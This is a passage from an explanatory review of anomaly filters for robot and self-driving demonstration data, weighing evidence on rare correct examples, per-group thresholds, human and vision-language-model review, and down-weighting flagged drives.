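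Hanslope and Aitchison did not test a filter, but careful behaviour could easily trigger false alarms. For example, a driver who creeps past parked cars near a school is going much slower than usual for that type of road. Deleting the drive would remove both the correct response and the evidence that the driver saw a serious risk.

### What rare examples contribute

Much of the evidence on the value of rare examples comes from image classification. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much a network depends on having seen a particular image:

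memorisation = P(correct on the image, trained with it) − P(correct on the image, trained without it)

If the network labels an image correctly 90% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, the image's memorisation score is 0.7. Images score high when the network can't reliably predict their labels from the rest of the data, either because they are unusual or because someone mislabelled them.

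Feldman and Zhang estimated these scores for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by training 2,000 networks on random subsets. About 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for a random 32%. The difference is modest, but some of the memorised images were mislabelled and presumably did not improve accuracy.

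For 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, at least one memorised training image substantially affected whether the network classified the test image correctly. In 1,298 of those cases, there was only one such training image. In the theory Feldman and Zhang were testing, a useful image of this kind can be statistically indistinguishable from a mislabelled one, so a learner has to memorise both to benefit from the useful one. A filter that removes mislabelled images may well remove useful ones too.

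*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a network trained with memorisation suppressed, on a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. On more common classes, suppression only sometimes improved accuracy.

Rare examples may even help in situations that nobody recorded. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) proves that a linear model which memorises rare features can make correct predictions when those features first occur together. By analogy, training a self-driving car on one drive on ice and another with a swerve might help it when it has to swerve on ice. However, the paper's experiments with neural networks used simple data, and the benefit depended on the type of network.

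### Rare tasks in robot data

Robots may need more than one example. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Majority*, trained a policy on ten simulated tasks, first with 38 to 47 demonstrations of each and then with a long-tailed set, in which the number fell from 46 for the most common task to 5 for the rarest. These are the results for the four rarest tasks:

| Task | Demonstrations in full set | Success | Demonstrations in long-tailed set | Success |
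|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl onto cabinet | 47 | 52.2% | 8 | 0% |
| Cream cheese into bowl | 39 | 41.1% | 7 | 2.2% |
| Wine bottle onto cabinet | 45 | 30.0% | 6 | 4.4% |
| Wine bottle onto rack | 38 | 11.1% | 5 | 0% |

Part of the drop comes from having less data overall, because the long-tailed set has 154 demonstrations and the full set has 435. Success on the most common task fell from 78.9% to 56.7% even though it kept all 46 of its demonstrations. So demonstrations of one task seem to help with others, and deleting them can lower success on those tasks too.

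The usual remedy for imbalanced data is to show the learner rare examples more often. Zhu and colleagues sampled each task with probability proportional to n^q, where n is its number of demonstrations and q is between 0 and 1. With q at 0.25, the wine-rack task's share of training rose from 3.2% to 7.9%, but the average success rate over all ten tasks barely changed. It was 26.5% without resampling, 25.1% with q at 0.75 or 0.5, and 27.1% with q at 0.25.

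Resampling failed because it only repeats the same few demonstrations. Five recordings of a wine bottle show at most five starting arrangements, however often the learner sees them. Zhu and colleagues found that the policy got worse mainly at reaching the object. On the seven rarer tasks, it was four times as likely to fail during the approach with the long-tailed set as with the full set, but only 1.6 times as likely to fail after a successful approach.

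They therefore took the part of a common demonstration in which the arm approaches an object, replaced that object with one from a rare task, and redrew the scene. This raised the average success rate from 26.5% to 36.1% in simulation and from 39.1% to 54.1% on six tasks with a real robot. Adding six demonstrations per task helped most. Adding nine was less effective, possibly because the added demonstrations show only the approach. The method depends on the rare task sharing its approach with a common one, and an emergency swerve may have no such counterpart in ordinary driving.

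### The missing measurement

These studies show that rare examples can be valuable, but they don't measure how often an anomaly filter removes them. To measure that, researchers would have to label the rare correct demonstrations in a robot dataset, run a filter, count how many it removes, and test the policy in the situations those demonstrations covered. The closest studies each leave out some of these steps.

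In *CuraEval*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested filters on simulated tasks, each with 300 demonstrations from operators of different skill. All the demonstrations had succeeded, including those the filters removed. None of the filtered datasets led to significantly better policies than the full data, although the tests could have missed a useful gain. Xu and colleagues counted how many demonstrations the filters kept from operators at each skill level, but did not break the counts down by how rare the behaviour was.

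*What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* shows that a filter can score well at detecting faulty demonstrations and still lead to a bad policy. The dataset had 16 clean demonstrations of a robot moving a bowl and 64 in which the gripper opened too early. Each filter kept the 60 demonstrations it rated best. The filter with the highest detection score, 0.804, led to a policy that succeeded 13.3% of the time, while one that scored 0.638 led to a policy that succeeded 90.0% of the time. The paper partly attributes the difference to "collateral removal", the loss of clean demonstrations that resemble faulty ones, but does not report how many each filter lost. The test was extreme, since even a perfect filter would have kept 44 faulty demonstrations.

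In the same test, an isolation forest tended to favour the faulty demonstrations, and the resulting policy was no better than one trained on all the data. In the faulty demonstrations, the arm dropped the bowl and then carried on with its gripper nearly idle, which looked typical, while the strong grasping action in the clean demonstrations looked unusual.

Bedi reached a similar conclusion with a simpler simulator. Two filters had fairly similar detection scores for early gripper release (0.86 and 0.76) but led to success rates of 48.0% and 37.3%, compared with 36.0% without a filter. Bedi argues that which clean demonstrations a filter discards matters as much as how well it ranks demonstrations. However, that study doesn't count the discarded clean demonstrations by type either.

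### The case for dropping rare strategies

Chen and colleagues defend Demo-SCORE's removal of rare strategies by arguing that a robot learns them badly and then fails when it tries them. Zhu and colleagues' results support part of this argument, because five to eight demonstrations of a task led to a success rate of at most 4.4%. Deleting demonstrations from which a robot learns so little may do almost no harm, and it could raise average success if the robot would otherwise attempt the rare strategy where a better one works.

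Keeping whatever looks different is not a safe way to protect rare behaviour, because unusual demonstrations can also be clumsy. One selection rule in the CuraEval tests favoured demonstrations whose paths added variety to the dataset. When Xu and colleagues used it to keep 75 of the 300 demonstrations of fitting a square nut onto a peg, 51 of the 75 came from the less skilled operators and only 2 from the most skilled. The resulting policy succeeded 41.7% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a policy trained on 75 demonstrations chosen at random.

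Other evidence is more favourable to variety. Sirigiri, de Lara and Agia (2026), in *Diversity You Can Actually Measure*, found that choosing a varied set of demonstrations led to higher success than choosing at random. An adapted version of their measure did not improve on random selection in the nut task, but that version left out a stage of the original method.

Reported gains from filtering can also depend on how researchers test the policy. On the same task, keeping only the shortest 75% of demonstrations initially seemed to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%. That test used the best result from any point in training, with 50 rollouts at each point. When Xu and colleagues instead tested the final policies with 200 rollouts, the success rate was 79.5% with the filtered data and 80.5% with the full data.

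Dropping a rare strategy makes sense only if a common one works in the same situation, and no common strategy works in the emergencies where drivers swerved. If 20 demonstrations are too few to teach the swerve, deleting them doesn't make the car safer, because it still can't handle the situation. The car needs more demonstrations or a person ready to take over.

### A separate threshold for each group

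One remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group from that group's own legitimate examples. The conformal rule then limits the false alarm rate within each group. At a 5% limit, this requires at least 19 checked examples from every group, so calibrating on swerves would use 19 of the 20 in the dataset. With fewer than 19, the rule gives an infinite threshold, and the filter keeps everything in the group, including its faults.

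In the plant study, Ding and colleagues found that separate thresholds left no species with the right answer missing from most of its lists. However, the lists grew from 1.57 species to 780 on average, which is useless to someone trying to identify a plant. They therefore tried a compromise:

threshold = τ · (group threshold) + (1 − τ) · (shared threshold)

They replaced infinite group thresholds with the highest possible score. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.99 cut the average list from 780 species to 7.6. This weakens the guarantee, because the overall error rate can in theory reach 2α instead of α, though it stayed close to α in their tests. Many anomaly scores have no highest possible value, so the designer of a demonstration filter would have to choose one.

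Their other compromise keeps a single threshold but divides the classifier's probability for a species by how common that species is. By Bayes' rule, this ranks species by how typical the photo is of each. The average list had 2.57 species, and the number of species with coverage below 50% fell from 421 to 180. An equivalent method for demonstrations would compare a swerve with other swerves in similar situations rather than with all driving.

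Someone still has to define the groups, and should define them by the situation instead of the manoeuvre. A group of "drives with a swerve" would include drivers who swerved while looking at their phones, and a lenient threshold would keep those drives too. Grouping "drives with a child in the road" avoids this, but only if the recording shows the child. Correct behaviour can still be discarded if nobody thought to define a group that includes it.

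### Asking a person

A person can often see information that an anomaly score omits. *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Safe Exploration through Anomaly Prediction and Intervention* (Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a detector find the outliers in driving data and a person sort them into correct and erroneous ones. The policy trains directly on the correct ones. The erroneous ones are used with a model of the environment to train a second system that predicts anomalies, so that the car can choose less risky actions as it explores. This is a position paper, so it presents a design and does not test it.

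Watching all 50 flagged drives would take just over eight hours. If the reviewer judges nine in ten correctly, 18 of the 20 swerves return to the dataset, along with about 3 of the 27 faulty drives. The reviewer would need video as well as the steering log.

Reviewing only flagged drives also makes the verdicts unrepresentative as training data for a new detector, because 54% of flagged drives are faulty, compared with 3% of all drives. *FairOD* (2020) warns that training on audited outliers can introduce bias through a feedback loop. The new detector also couldn't learn from the three faulty drives that the first one missed. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged drives would help, but 100 drives would take nearly 17 hours to review and would include, on average, less than one of those three.

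### Asking a vision-language model

A model that interprets images and text could do some of this review. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, built a system called FIDeL that separates harmless deviations from failures while a robot works:

1. It compares the camera image with a summary of normal demonstrations, and finds the moment in them that matches best.
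2. If enough of the image exceeds a conformal threshold, it marks the moment as anomalous.
3. A vision-language model, Qwen 2.5, receives a description of the task, the matching image from a demonstration, the current image and a map of the suspicious areas. It decides whether the deviation is harmless or a failure.

In tests by Rolland and colleagues, harmless deviations included a person walking past in the background and loose screws on the work surface. When they counted these as normal, the detector's share of correctly passed moments fell by 23 points on a soldering task. Adding the vision-language model recovered much of this loss. The full system caught 85.8% of failure moments and passed 74.8% of the others. On a separate set of ten tasks, it was 17.38 points more accurate at detecting failures than existing methods.

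The 74.8% includes moments that the detector never flagged, so it doesn't show how many harmless anomalies the model correctly identified as harmless. The model also misclassified a few real failures as harmless, and it takes a lot of computation. Rolland and colleagues add that the system can miss errors in the order of actions, such as pressing the right buttons in the wrong sequence.

FIDeL monitors a running robot, and these tests did not use it to clean up demonstrations. Screening would suit it in some ways, because the model would only have to examine each flagged recording once and would not need to respond in real time. It could also recognise a child in an image, which a detector limited to speed and steering data can't. But if the camera didn't capture the reason for a swerve, the model would have no better basis for judging it than the detector.

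### Collecting more, or deleting less

If a reviewer confirms that a flagged demonstration is correct, the designer can collect more like it. The extra demonstrations help the learner, make the behaviour look less anomalous, and provide examples for setting a group threshold. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) treats filtering existing demonstrations and choosing new ones under a fixed budget as separate tasks. It also notes that selecting demonstrations by intuitive measures of quality can produce worse policies than selecting them at random.

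How long it takes to collect more demonstrations depends on whether people can produce the situation on demand. Recording another 30 emergency swerves would take about 1,500 ordinary drives, or 250 hours. Staging them on a closed track with a dummy would be much quicker, but drivers who expect the dummy may react differently. The new demonstrations should vary in speed, distance and road layout, because repeating the same few examples did not help in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

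Lowering the weight of flagged demonstrations takes less effort than any of these. With a weight of 0.1, the 27 faulty drives count as about 3, and the 20 swerves count as 2 instead of none. In theory, behaviour cloning can keep a rare correct action at this weight if no demonstration shows a different action in the same state, but a real network may barely learn the action from so little weighted data. Lowering weights is riskier when the method learns a reward. In the earlier two-action example, a wrongly low score almost eliminated the good action.

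A low weight also lets faulty demonstrations keep some influence, especially in states that no correct demonstration covers. It makes most sense as a temporary measure. If a reviewer has time for only 20 of the 50 flagged drives, the other 30 can keep a low weight until somebody watches them.
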